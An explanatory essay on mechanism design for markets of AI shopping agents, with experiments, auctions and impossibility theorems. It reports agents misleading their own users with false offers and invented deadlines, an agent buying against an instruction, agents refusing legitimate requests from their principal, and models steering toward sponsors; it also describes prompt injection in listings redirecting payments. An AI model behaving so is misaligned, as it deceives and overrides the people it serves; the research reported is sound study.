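# Mechanism Design for Markets of Autonomous AI Agents, and Its Limits

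## How markets of AI agents work and what human incentives require

In a market of AI agents, software does some or all of the searching, bargaining, bidding, pricing and paying that people used to do. An agent is an AI system that takes such actions without a human approving each one, and its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose market rules that lead to a good result even when participants pursue their own ends and know things the rule-maker does not. Economists developed it for people and firms. In autumn 2026, Meta and OpenAI both released personal agents that can shop, which made it a practical question whether mechanism design also works for software that trades faster, or in greater numbers, than people can review.

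### One purchase, and where incentives enter it

In a hypothetical sale, Marta wants a second-hand bicycle and tells her agent to find one with a sound frame at a reasonable price. The agent searches a resale platform and finds one worth $300 to Marta, though she has never stated that figure. The shop selling it also has an agent, and would rather keep the bicycle than sell it for less than $220. The two agents exchange offers for a few seconds and agree on $250. The platform transfers the money and keeps a fee. If the frame arrives cracked, Marta can complain to the platform or her card company or, as a last resort, go to court.

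The surplus of this trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, here $80. At a price of $250, Marta gets $50 of it and the shop gets $30, before the fee. At $290 the surplus would still be $80, but Marta would keep only $10. So a market can look perfectly efficient when judged by total surplus, even if one side's agents get poor deals for the people they work for.

People can attach a reward or a penalty to this sale at four points: the instruction, the market rule, the platform sanction and the law. In the instruction, Marta could have set a price ceiling or told the agent to ask before paying. The market rule is how the platform turns offers into a deal and decides who pays for the service. OpenAI's earlier checkout feature, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4% of each sale, which would be $10 on the bicycle, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that merchants found this too expensive.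 Amazon has already used a platform sanction, blocking Meta's agent, Muse, from shopping on its site, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. The law can impose refunds, damages and fines, though who is legally responsible for an agent's purchase is still contested.

### The vocabulary of mechanism design

A participant's type is what it privately knows about itself. Marta's type is the most she would pay, $300, and the shop's is the least it would accept, $220. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns what participants report or do into outcomes and payments. In a simple mechanism, each side sends the platform a number, and if the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes through at the midpoint. Honest numbers give a price of $260. But Marta's agent can save her $30 by sending $240, which lowers the price to $230. The shop's agent can similarly raise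 the price by sending a number above $220.

In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Under the midpoint rule, if the two sides know each other's limits, both sending $250 is an equilibrium. A lower number from Marta's agent would prevent the sale, and a higher one would only raise the price. Both sending $225 and both sending $295 are also equilibria. The rule doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, so the more stubborn or better-informed agent could take most of the surplus.

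A mechanism is incentive-compatible when each participant does best by reporting its type truthfully. The midpoint rule is not incentive-compatible, but a fixed price is. Suppose the platform posts a price of $250 and each side answers yes or no. Marta's answer cannot change the price, so a false answer can only make her miss a good deal or accept a bad one. However, a fixed price can also prevent trades that could have benefited both sides. If the bicycle had been worth only $240 to Marta, she would have refused to pay $250, even though the two sides still had $20 of surplus to share.

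The general definition, as Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, sets it out, is an inequality. In slightly simplified notation:

u(F(t, s), t) ≥ u(F(t′, s), t)

Here t is a participant's true type, t′ is any false report it might send, s stands for everyone else's reports, F is the rule that turns reports into an outcome, and u measures how good that outcome is for the participant. The inequality has to hold for every t, t′ and s, so that honesty pays whatever the others do. A weaker version requires it only on average, given how likely the others' various types are. (Novikov calls the party who sets the rules the "principal" and everybody under them an "agent". In this older usage Marta herself would be an agent.)

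The field goes back to papers that Leonid Hurwicz wrote between 1960 and 1973. Economists had been arguing about the merits of rival economic systems, including decentralised planning. Hurwicz reframed the argument around who has to tell what to whom, and whether they have reason to tell the truth. In the 1970s several theorists, Roger Myerson among them, proved the revelation principle, which states that any result a mechanism reaches in equilibrium can also be reached by a mechanism that asks participants for their private information and has honest answers as an equilibrium. Designers could therefore consider only rules under which honesty is an equilibrium, and in 1981 Myerson published the auction that earns a seller the most on average. Eric Maskin had shown in 1977 which goals a rule can achieve in every equilibrium. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the Nobel prize in economics in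 2007.

The theory assumes that the participant knows its own wants, t, which it uses to judge the outcome on both sides of the inequality. That is a fair assumption about a factory manager, who knows the plant's costs but may have reasons to misstate them. The difficulty there is getting the manager to report them truthfully. Marta's agent, however, has to infer what she wants from one sentence and perhaps her old emails. If the bicycle is worth $300 to her but the agent concludes that it is worth $350, the agent will accept a posted price of $330 and leave her $30 worse off, even though the rule worked as its designers intended.

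### How much people hand over

The damage such a mistake can do depends on how much Marta has delegated. *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026), a lawyer's guide to the compliance risks, describes what amount to three levels of delegation. In assisted buying, the software finds and compares products and fills the basket, but the user approves the payment. In buying under preset conditions, the user sets the terms beforehand, such as "buy it if the price drops below $250", and the software pays once they are met. In open-ended delegation, the user states a goal, such as getting to work without a car, and the agent decides what to buy and when. On a strict reading, assisted-buying software is an agent while it searches and negotiates, but not at the payment stage.

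The two best-known consumer products sit mostly at the cautious end. Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI released Dots, which run inside ChatGPT, three weeks later. Both keep working after the user closes the app and ask for approval before doing anything consequential, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). Dots also have custom rules and an automatic review step, which could move some tasks up to the preset level. Payment firms are building for that level too. Visa and OpenAI agreed in June to let users set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals, while Visa handles fraud and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

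Muse grew quickly, reaching 10 million users in the United States and Canada by late October (TheWrap, *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*). Meta's chief executive said that around a quarter of them use it daily (Asianet Newsable, *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*). Shopping is the most common use, averaging $200 per purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Dots started on a $100-a-month plan. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). None of these figures separates purchases that a person approved from those that no one approved.

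Surveys get a little closer. *Salesforce* (2026), in the Greek financial paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports the software company's survey of more than 2,500 consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. About 31% had tried a personal agent, mainly to compare prices and products. Of those users, 19% had used the agent at the payment stage, or about 6% of all respondents. KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* gives a similar Salesforce figure of about 8% of shoppers who have had an agent buy something for them, and reports that one in five now starts a search in an AI tool. The best available proxy for open-ended delegation is probably the share of agent users who give the agent unrestricted access to their financial details, which is 9%, or under 3% of all respondents. A further 36% of agent users said they had set up a separate credit card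 just for the agent. This is a sensible way to limit spending, but the share is nearly twice that of users who had ever paid through the agent, so either many of these cards are still unused or people answered imprecisely.

There are other reasons to treat such numbers with caution. The fraud-prevention firm SEON found that 68% of American adults use an AI agent every week (The Paypers, *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*). That is hard to reconcile with Salesforce's finding that 31% had ever tried one, unless respondents understood the term quite differently. Both companies also sell products for this market. Sales data are hard to interpret too. Adobe reported that on Cyber Monday visitors arriving from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, but etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) points out that Adobe counts people who clicked a link, so its figure doesn't show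 how often AI handled the whole purchase. Quantum Metric, an analytics firm, found that in the days before Cyber Monday AI-referred visitors bought less often than average (on 3.01% of visits, against 3.82%), and that automated shopping agents placed far fewer orders than humans.

It is not clear that people are moving toward delegating more to AI agents. Signicat, an identity-checking company, found that 19% of European consumers would trust AI with a small purchase and 8% with an expensive one, according to IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026). In an Accenture study covered by Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (2026), one consumer in ten already trusts agents to complete transactions without approval. Interest in a related use, letting AI manage one's money directly, fell among Americans from 20% in autumn 2025 to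 16% in summer 2026, according to the monthly surveys behind PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt*. As of December 2026, consumers commonly use AI to help them buy, a minority let it buy under preset conditions, and open-ended delegation is rare.

### Three conditions for an incentive to reach an agent

A fine or a reward matters only if it changes what some agent does. The following working test is a yardstick for comparing auctions, bans, brakes and lawsuits; it is not a theorem, and no statute contains it. An incentive can reach an agent only if

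1. the gain or loss falls on someone able to change the agent;
2. others can observe the agent's conduct and attribute it to that agent and its principal;
3. the response comes before the harm is irreversible.

Marta's agent has no savings to lose, so if it buys a cracked bicycle, the loss has to fall on a person or firm that can change its instructions, its permissions or the underlying model. Marta controls the instructions, and the agent's maker controls the model. The public seems to favour holding the maker responsible. In a SEON survey reported by The Paypers, 885 people gave an opinion on who should answer for a fraudulent purchase by an agent. Of these, 65% named the company behind the agent and 14% named themselves. Making the shop refund Marta may be fair to her without improving her agent, because the shop cannot change it.

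Paying a party that can change an agent does not guarantee that the agent will serve its principal. Engadget reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on transactions that Muse brings about. Meta can change Muse, so this incentive will affect the agent, but it may favour sellers who pay over deals that suit the user. Testing whether the money reaches a party that can change the agent shows which incentives can work, but whether they serve the principal needs a separate argument.

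Attributing an agent's purchase is hard even with good records. In August, Fortune (2026) described a case in which a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's log shows an order from the shopper's account, the agent company's log shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's log shows a charge. All three may be accurate, yet nothing in them ties the charge to the task. Retailers have a milder version of this problem. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) found that they can see AI agents visiting their sites but cannot connect the visits to sales. Earp-Thomas recommends an auditable record of what the user permitted, what the agent did and what transaction resulted. Such a record would settle the shirt case, provided the companies involved keep their parts of it in a form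 that can be linked.

The level of delegation matters most for the timing of safeguards. A buyer can return a shirt but can't take back a home address that the agent has given to a fraudster. Assisted buying addresses this by having a person approve every payment. IT-Online reports that 39% of consumers in Signicat's survey wanted to keep final approval, the largest share for any safeguard. That is workable for buying bicycles, but not for an agent that sends ten offers a second. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per decision can make 120 an hour, so checking that agent's 36,000 hourly offers would take 300 people. At that speed, safeguards have to be in place before trading starts. A spending cap is the simplest kind because it limits the loss without supervision, but it has to apply to total spending. With a cap of only $300 per purchase, an agent could still spend $6,000 on twenty bicycles.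 Where harm would spread through a whole market, the candidates are automatic trading halts and, more drastically, a "sandbox economy" that separates agents' dealings from the human economy.

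## How well agents carry their principals' wishes into a market

A spending cap limits how much money Marta's agent can lose, but the agent still has to buy the right bicycle at a good price. It has to find out what she wants, work from instructions that express it, search the market, bargain and close the deal. Each step can lose part of what she wants, and later steps rarely recover it. If the instructions give the wrong frame size, even an agent that bargains very well will buy her a cheap bicycle that doesn't fit.

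### Finding out what the principal wants

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that people can't specify in advance what they would choose in every possible case, just as they can't write a contract that covers every contingency. An agent's choices will therefore always differ somewhat from the ones its principal would have made. Marta asked for a bicycle with a sound frame at a reasonable price, but didn't mention that she carries it up to the fourth floor, so her agent may choose one that is too heavy for her.

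Small errors of this kind can outweigh the benefit of nearly effortless search. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's survey describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which "AI clones" look for matches for the people they represent. A clone can search an unlimited population, but it is a slightly inaccurate copy of its person. If enough characteristics matter, the person does better by meeting two candidates face to face, because the clone finds a match that suits itself, and small errors in many characteristics add up to a large difference between the clone and the person. The result is less worrying for shopping, since fewer characteristics matter in choosing a bicycle than in choosing a spouse. It suggests that delegation should work best for goods that a few facts can describe.

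The best evidence from real people and real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Agents with instructions based on those interviews then traded on the company's Slack, posting listings and haggling in ordinary language. No one could intervene or approve a deal. Afterwards the employees met to swap the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

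Claude bought a snowboard for a man who already owned an identical one. Anthropic took this partly as a sign that Claude had inferred his taste accurately, which seems fair. But the interview evidently hadn't established what he had at home, and negotiating more skillfully could not have made up for that.

### Turning wishes into instructions

Even people who know what they want may instruct an agent badly. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra isolated the skill of instructing an agent by giving every participant the same goal. Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, which would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so each deal had $4,000 of surplus to divide. Participants could test their instructions in simulation as often as they liked,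 and they earned a bigger bonus the more surplus their agents won.

When agents negotiated for people, outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves in the same setting, with clusters at an equal split and at zero. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while a numerical summary of the wording of their instructions explained 63%. Using a better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) adds that gender and personality helped predict results even though the agents had no information about either, and that some of these effects were the reverse of those in human negotiations.

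Project Deal seems to point the other way. Some employees asked for a friendly agent, while others wanted one that would negotiate hard and start with low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what it sold for or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the asking prices they had named in the interview, which were about $26 higher on average.

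The two results may differ because the experiments collected and compared instructions differently. In Imas and colleagues' experiment, participants wrote all of their agents' strategic instructions themselves. In Project Deal, the same interviewer questioned everyone, and the instructions being compared differed mostly in attitude. The effect of the asking prices suggests that the numbers in an instruction matter more than its tone. If so, a good interview might protect people who are bad at writing instructions, though neither experiment tested this.

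Instructions can also be too tough. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that it can help to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. Human negotiators have their own motives, but a principal can in theory choose an AI agent's aims freely. Suppose Marta tells her agent never to go above $240. If the shop's agent gives way, she keeps at least $60 of the $80 surplus. But if the shop has told its own agent never to go below $280, there is no sale and the $80 is lost. Hadfield and Koh worry that a race to choose ever tougher agents could destroy surplus in this way.

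### Searching the market

The case for delegation is probably strongest at the search stage. Someone choosing a restaurant will look at a few menus, while an agent can ask dozens of restaurants about prices and parking. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that this easier communication gives consumers and businesses more options.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and an order that lacked any of them was worthless. The customer's gain from an order was

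U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the need met, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer whose meal costs $15 on average therefore gains $16 from a suitable order at $14, and loses $14 on an unsuitable one. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

Agents using the leading models wrote their own search queries and did better than two simple benchmarks: choosing at random among the businesses with the right menu, and choosing the cheapest of them. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, several models came close to the theoretical optimum. So agents that started from good search results could handle the questions, comparisons and payment competently. This benefits customers, who otherwise have to do the tiring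 work of filling gaps in their information themselves, according to Microsoft's own summary, *Magentic Marketplace*.

Longer lists of search results made outcomes worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its outcomes also got worse.

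Businesses could also tamper with their own descriptions. Bansal and colleagues tried fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and prompt injection, which is text in a listing written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to the most aggressive injections. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, injections often redirected all payments to the manipulative business. The fake awards and reviews also influenced the two small models.

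The layout of a product page can sway an agent's choice even when the page is honest. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents eight products in two rows and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to pick a product in the top row as an otherwise identical one below it in the same column. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models favored different columns, and telling an agent to ignore position barely reduced the effect. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

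Sellers can exploit such habits just by rewriting a product's description to appeal to the buying agents. When a seller's AI did this in the same experiments, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model, though only a quarter of the individual attempts produced a significant gain.

The models in these two sets of experiments are now more than a year old, and their makers have released stronger ones. Allouah and colleagues found that newer releases made fewer outright mistakes, so today's agents probably miss fewer bargains. Position effects seem less likely to disappear on their own, because they were strong even in models that followed simple instructions almost perfectly.

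### Bargaining

Agents are fairly good at reaching deals that benefit both sides. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models bargained over supply deals in which the buyer had private information. Even the worst combination of model and conditions, which used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, captured 72.6% of the possible surplus. This percentage doesn't measure how the two sides divided the surplus.

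Project Deal gives an idea of how much the split can depend on the agent. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know that the models differed or which run was real. The real run used only Opus, and its agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items.

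Random assignment made it possible to estimate what the stronger model was worth. The p-value below is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
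| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so the price differences amount to about a fifth of a typical sale. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they overstate Opus agents' advantage in haggling if those agents also found better opportunities.

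Participants hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 unfair to the other, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could hide unfair deals, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out. Anthropic also asked people to rank the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in each run. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, this is compatible with either no preference or a fairly clear preference for Opus.

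Participants were broadly happy with the service. Most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such an agent. Their answers deserve some weight because they had exchanged real possessions and hadn't had to haggle. But they were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agent, and they traded with colleagues using a budget the company had given them. Anthropic calls the project a pilot with a self-selected pool. A market of strangers and professional sellers could be much less friendly.

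Strangers may press an agent to reveal what it knows. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a car sale in which the owner asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000. She tells her agent not to reveal that minimum or that she is keen to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the agent answers $12,000. The buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the owner seems pretty motivated.

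Li and Shi tested 13 models on conversations like this. Nine failed in less than 20% of cases, sometimes by leaking information and sometimes by refusing legitimate requests. Three failed more than half the time, almost always by refusing things their own principal wanted, such as a summary of her notes. The prompts and training methods that Li and Shi tried reduced one kind of failure only by increasing the other. (Li works for Pine AI, whose agents negotiate bills for consumers, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject.) If Marta's agent works out that she would pay $300 and leaks this, the shop's agent can hold out for $295.

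### Closing the deal

Some agents accept an offer too early. In the Magentic Marketplace experiments, agents took the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. This saves time and does no harm if the offers are equally good, but the customer loses out if a better one would have arrived later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this behavior helps explain why longer lists of results lowered welfare. Accepting the first proposal also gives businesses a reason to compete on reply speed instead of price or quality.

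An obvious remedy is to involve the person, as Muse and Dots do before consequential actions. Microsoft recommends that agents assist human decision-making rather than replace it. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured the effect of involving the user, with newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. In some of their 11,200 negotiations, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In others, it could consult the user throughout, and the user had to consent to the final deal. Parties with an involved user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when users had a proper conversation with the agent at the start but gave only passive replies afterwards. Users who only ever sent messages like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

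Involvement also led agents to mislead or pressure their own users in 14.3% of games. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. So a person's approval is only reliable if the agent accurately describes what it is asking them to approve. Another language model played the users in these experiments, and real people may be easier or harder to mislead.

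People may also insist on more control than is good for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 people, participants preferred an AI adviser, but groups earned the highest average surplus when they could delegate to the AI. For small purchases, some people may do better by letting the agent complete the purchase.

### When the agent's supplier earns from sellers

The losses so far have mostly come from mistakes. A supplier that earns money from sellers, as Meta plans to with Muse, may also steer its agent deliberately. Ordinary advertising may be the lesser concern, because Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents were less likely to choose a product if the page labelled it as sponsored. But the supplier can put a preference for sponsors directly into the agent's hidden instructions.

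Wu, Liu and colleagues tested how models handle this conflict in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). In one test, models were given instructions that mildly favoured a sponsor, whose flight was nearly twice as expensive as the alternative. According to the AI-marketing site Goodie, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. In another test, GPT-5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up a sponsored option 94% of the time, according to FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026). These experiments show that steering would work with many models, but not that any supplier is doing it.

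Users can counter sponsored recommendations with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated a set of experiments on these recommendations with twelve models, and a thirty-token user prompt asking for a table removed the effect in every model. The defence doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products. It also helps most when someone reads the table, and a person who has delegated the whole purchase may never see it.

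Steering is also hard to detect from outside. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) audited 1,536 answers to product questions. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. This makes ChatGPT sound more like a friend with an opinion, but it isn't evidence that advertisers influenced that opinion. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so an auditor would need many repetitions to distinguish bias from ordinary variation. An individual buyer has even less evidence. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* notes that an agent may save its user time without showing whether it has an incentive to promote sponsored products. The supplier has no incentive to reveal this unless consumer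 law creates one.

### Errors that cancel and errors that move prices

An agent that buys the wrong thing harms its principal. If many agents do so, prices may also stop reflecting what people want, which affects everyone in the market. Hadfield and Koh argue that this wider harm does not arise if each buyer is small relative to the market and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero.

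Suppose 10,000 households each want 10 kg of coffee a year, and each household's agent independently orders either 2 kg too much or 2 kg too little, with equal probability. Every household gets the wrong amount, but the typical error in the total is only 2 × √10,000 = 200 kg, or 0.2% of the 100,000 kg that people want, so the price hardly moves. Now suppose all the agents run on one model that always orders 2 kg too much. Demand rises to 120,000 kg and pushes up the price. Growers plant coffee that nobody wants, and people who do their own shopping also pay more.

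Shared errors seem likely when a few models serve most buyers. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands sold nothing. If millions of people delegate to the same model, its quirks shift demand as a change in public taste would. A supplier that steered all its agents toward the same sellers would have the same effect.

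Shared biases can sometimes help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which the gap between an agent's choices and its principal's preferences lowers prices, and consumers can be better off despite the agent's mistakes. But the effect depends on the particular bias, which a model's supplier can change with an update. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top, and market share shifted substantially between products.

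## Auction and matching rules that reward honest reports

An agent that knows what its principal wants may still gain by misreporting it, as Marta's agent could under the midpoint rule. A fixed price removes that incentive but blocks some trades that would benefit both sides. When several buyers compete, an auction can reward honest reports and still give the bicycle to the buyer who values it most.

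### The second-price auction

Suppose three buyers' agents bid for the bicycle, which is worth $300 to Marta, $270 to the second buyer and $240 to the third. In a second-price auction, each agent submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, Marta gets the bicycle for $270 and is $30 better off.

Her agent can't improve on this. Any bid above $270 wins at the same price, so bidding $280 saves nothing, and bidding $260 loses the bicycle. A bid above $300 changes the result only if a rival also bids more than $300. If a rival bid $320, a bid of $350 would make Marta pay $320 for a bicycle she values at $300. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) gives the general reason, which goes back to a 1961 paper by William Vickrey. A bidder's own bid never sets the price it pays, so bidding below its true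 value can only lose profitable trades, and bidding above it can only win unprofitable ones. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the rivals do.

The argument assumes that the platform reports the second-highest bid truthfully and that each bidder is a separate principal. If the shop bid $290 for its own bicycle under another name, Marta would pay $20 more. This is false-name bidding, in which one principal takes part under several identities.

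### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism applies the same idea to many goods and many winners. Participants report how much each possible outcome is worth to them. The platform chooses the outcome with the highest total, and each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − (W − vᵢ)

W is the total reported value of the best outcome, vᵢ is participant i's share of it, and W₋ᵢ is the best total the others could reach if i stayed away. The part in brackets, W − vᵢ, is what the others get with i present. For the single bicycle, W and vᵢ are both $300 and W₋ᵢ is $270, so Marta again pays $270.

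Now suppose the shop also sells a trailer. Marta still wants only the bicycle, which she values at $300, and Ben wants only the trailer, which he values at $100. A courier firm would pay $350 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. The best outcome gives the bicycle to Marta and the trailer to Ben, for a total value of $400. Without Marta, the courier firm would win both items, which it values at $350. With her, the other bidders get only Ben's $100 in value, so she pays the difference, $250. By the same calculation, Ben pays $350 − $300 = $50.

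Marta's gain is her value minus her payment, or W − W₋ᵢ. Her report can't change W₋ᵢ, so she does best when the platform finds the outcome with the highest true total, and an honest report lets it do that. The shop does less well, receiving $300 in all although the courier firm offered $350.

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses VCG payments to assign clients' requests to competing AI models. In simulations, the system cut the average cost of service by 35%, though part of the saving came from sending follow-up requests to models that had already processed the conversation. VCG requires the platform to find the exact best assignment, because payments based on an approximate one no longer guarantee honesty. The clients' payments also may not match what the models' owners should receive. The paper proves honesty only for the clients and assumes that the models' costs are honest because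 the platform can measure them.

### What the revelation principle leaves out

The revelation principle seems to show that rules that reward honest reports are always available. Given any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, a designer can build a new mechanism in which participants report their types and the platform plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Lying to the platform would then amount to playing another type's strategy in the old mechanism, which no participant could gain by doing. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it produces the same outcome as the old equilibrium.

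A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is a simple case. If three bidders' values are spread evenly between zero and the same maximum, each bids two-thirds of its value in equilibrium. In the honest version, the bidders report their values to the platform, which bids two-thirds of each value on their behalf.

This result shows which outcomes are possible, but the honest version may not be practical. An ordinary negotiation may settle after a few questions, while its honest equivalent may require a complete report of everyone's preferences. With 20 goods, there are more than a million possible packages to value. Aldridge argues that AI agents can report with little effort how much a few features matter to their principals, but not complete rankings of the options. The computation needed to find the best allocation from the reports can grow exponentially with the number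 of goods, and nobody trades until it is finished. Participants also have to trust the platform with their true limits. If the platform uses Marta's $300 limit to set prices the next time she shops, her honest report may cost her money.

### Two impossibility results

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a limit on collective choice that holds even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a rule can select any of at least three options, lets participants rank the options in any order, and uses neither payments nor chance. If honest ranking is a dominant strategy for everyone, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one participant's favorite always wins.

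Plurality voting shows the problem. Suppose five colleagues' agents vote on a restaurant. Two vote for A and two for B, and the fifth colleague likes C best, then B, then A. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so the fifth agent does better by voting for B and breaking the tie. Dropping one of the assumptions can avoid the result. VCG does this by using payments. Restricting the preferences people can have also can work. For example, if colleagues are choosing an office temperature and each prefers settings closer to their favorite, picking the median favorite gives nobody a reason to lie.

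The second theorem concerns trade between one buyer and one seller. The second-price auction gives buyers no reason to misstate their values, but the shop could still claim that it needs $280 for a bicycle it would sell for $220. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no mechanism can fully solve this problem. The theorem assumes, as Aldridge sets out, that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and independent, and that their possible ranges overlap. Under these assumptions, no mechanism can simultaneously complete every beneficial trade, make honesty an equilibrium, leave both sides willing to take part and run without an outside subsidy.

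The standard example returns to the midpoint rule, but now neither side knows the other's limit. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, both sides follow straight-line rules:

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only if v − c ≥ 1/4, so trades with a smaller surplus fail. For positive values, the gap d = v − c has density 1 − d. Integrating d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1 gives an average surplus of 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every beneficial trade went through. The two sides therefore capture 27/32 of the possible surplus, or about 84%. The 44% of beneficial trades they miss are the least valuable ones.

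Suppose Marta's value for the bicycle and the shop's cost can each range from $200 to $400. If the bicycle is worth $300 to Marta and costs the shop $220, her agent bids $283, the shop's agent asks $263, and they trade at $273. If it is worth only $260 to her, her agent bids $257 and the sale fails, although it would have created $40 of surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, with these ranges, no unsubsidised mechanism can achieve more than 84% of the possible surplus on average. The midpoint rule also has other equilibria, some much worse.

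A market designer therefore has to choose what to give up. VCG would complete every beneficial trade, but Marta would pay $220, the shop would receive $300, and someone else would have to cover the $80. A platform could instead force people to trade at a loss, which few would accept. Giving up truthfulness, which Aldridge also lists, would not help. If a dishonest equilibrium completed every beneficial trade, then by the revelation principle an honest mechanism could do the same, and the theorem rules that out.

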